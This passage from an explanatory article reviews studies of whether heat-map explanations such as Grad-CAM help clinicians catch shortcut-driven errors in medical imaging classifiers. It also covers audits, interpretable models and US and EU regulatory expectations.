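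Both halvings are large, but their exact size is uncertain. The raw counts for recommendations seen first give an odds ratio of 0.38, while the researchers' adjusted model gives 0.56, a smaller reduction. The maps also came in the last session, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the same examinations.

How the researchers created the errors matters even more for shortcuts. They altered the recommendation after the model had produced it, so the Grad-CAM map presumably still explained the original prediction. If the model had correctly flagged a suspicious mass and the researchers lowered its category, the mass could still be bright on the map, and an alert radiologist would be helped by the contradiction. When a shortcut causes the error, there is no such contradiction because the map and the prediction come from the same faulty computation.

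That may explain part of the difference from Jabbour and colleagues' result. The participants also differed, since breast radiologists interpret mammograms every day, whereas many hospital clinicians rely on a radiologist's report. Pesapane and colleagues studied only six readers at one hospital, so their results show only that heat maps can reduce automation bias under some conditions. The results don't show that heat maps protect against a model that has learned a shortcut.

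#### Trust, accuracy and safety across 51 studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of this kind in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Of these, 37 tested attribution methods, and the median number of clinicians per study was ten. The table covers all types of explanation and counts studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
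|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Higher trust is a benefit only if the model is sound. Clinicians who trust a model would give the same answer on a questionnaire whether the model is sound or relies on a shortcut. The two studies with positive safety results don't support the usual heat map, because both used designs meant to make clinicians think harder. One showed similar cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis.

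Some of the studies counted for diagnostic accuracy compare AI plus an explanation with no AI at all, so they can't isolate the effect of the explanation. Jin and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects by having 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans in three steps. Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made after seeing the map were wrong.

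Results outside the laboratory are mixed. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians predictions and Grad-CAM maps for COVID-19 radiographs during routine work, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres with a system that included Grad-CAM. Jin and colleagues' results show that a gain like this can come mostly from the prediction rather than the map.

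Adding detail doesn't reliably help either. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, and their diagnoses were less accurate than with the simplest version. In the largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues discuss, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those heat maps by hand, so faults in an attribution method can't explain the failure.

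Buijing and Sent (2025) found that clinicians' trust in a melanoma classifier varied considerably with the type of explanation. They didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, so the result can't show whether an explanation would help a dermatologist notice that a classifier relied on a shortcut such as a dark corner of the image.

Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples or clinical concepts more promising than heat maps. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 people preferred counterfactual images to LIME and LRP maps, but none of them had medical expertise. In a smaller study of 16 clinicians, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. A counterfactual image shows what would have to change for the classifier to give a different result, which could make a shortcut easier to recognise than a heat map does, but neither study tested this directly.

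### Reassurance, audits and interpretable models

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify trust in a prediction for an individual patient. When a heat map highlights part of a lung, the clinician still has to decide what the model detected there, and people tend to assume it was what they would have looked for. The three researchers prefer to rely on thorough testing, including at other hospitals, and think explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model's overall behaviour.

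The evidence on clinicians mostly supports the objection to using saliency maps as reassurance. But testing a classifier at other hospitals can miss shortcuts that also work there, so the tests also need to compare groups of patients within each hospital, such as those with and without chest drains.

Rudin raised a more fundamental objection in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, arguing that any explanation separate from a model must be wrong about it in some cases, because an explanation that was always right would amount to the model itself. Rudin therefore wants developers to build directly interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. One such design is the concept bottleneck model. In DeGrave's example of skin lesions, a neural network first scores named features, such as asymmetry and colour, and a simple formula then turns these scores into a diagnosis. DeGrave had not seen this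 design in clinical use by 2024.

In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) object that transparent models often can't handle images as complex as medical scans, and they describe a fundamental trade-off between performance and transparency. Attri-Net is a counterexample on chest radiographs, since it matched an ordinary network's performance while predicting from its own map. But an interpretable last step doesn't remove shortcuts from the steps before it. A concept bottleneck model might score "asymmetry" partly from the type of camera, and its simple formula would then carry that error into its prediction.

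People who defend maps as an audit tool blame careless use for many of the maps' failures. DeGrave argues that unsystematic use has limited what explanations can reveal, and that a proper audit needs many images and medical experts. Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*. Their model estimates the thickness of the heart's walls and the width of its main pumping chamber. They excluded portable AP films from the start so that the model wouldn't learn to link those films with sicker patients.

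The team used LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that also works on earlier layers, on all 3,667 test radiographs. They made a map for each of three measurements at each of seven layers, about 77,000 maps in total. The deepest layer highlighted a broad area around the heart. Earlier layers also highlighted some pacemakers, which an auditor could have missed by looking only at the deepest layer. Pacemakers are common in patients with heart disease, so a classifier could use them as a shortcut.

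Bhave and colleagues then removed patients with pacemakers, implanted defibrillators or transplants from the data, retrained the model and found no significant change in performance. This shows that a model can do the task without those cues, but not that the original model ignored them. The team could have tested that by painting out the pacemakers and checking whether the original model's output changed.

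The maps also couldn't show the influence of age and sex, which the model received as separate numbers. The team tested these separately and found that age and sex alone gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.59. A network could also identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly, and the AUROC for severe thickening of the heart muscle fell from 0.79 in New York to 0.67 at Stanford. The audit made a pacemaker shortcut less likely but didn't explain that drop.

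The disagreement is smaller than the arguments suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations for examining a model's general behaviour, and Bhave and colleagues concede that their maps don't make individual predictions transparent. Both could agree on using many maps to find candidates for further tests. The practical dispute is over what this means for clinical use. HealthExec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses*, for example, cites the COVID-19 study as a reason to bar unexplained AI from reading medical images. But the researchers in that study spent a long time comparing maps and editing images, which a clinician who glances at one heat map during a shift can't do.

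### What regulators ask for

American and European rules call for transparency in broad terms, but neither requires saliency maps. According to the University of Michigan's summary of guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency wants developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review its reasoning. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis of its advice themselves, but this exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Adding a heat map to an image classifier therefore doesn't exempt it from FDA oversight.

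The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires human oversight, and the people responsible for that oversight must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Borra and colleagues identify transparency, documentation and human oversight as the main expectations on both sides of the Atlantic.

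Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models before anyone had shown that they did. Developers can provide more useful transparency by documenting, for example, where the training images came from, how the model performs with and without suspected cues, and how its output changes when those cues are edited. If the product also displays heat maps, they should test the maps with clinicians on cases where a known shortcut causes the model to make a mistake, including some where the map looks plausible.
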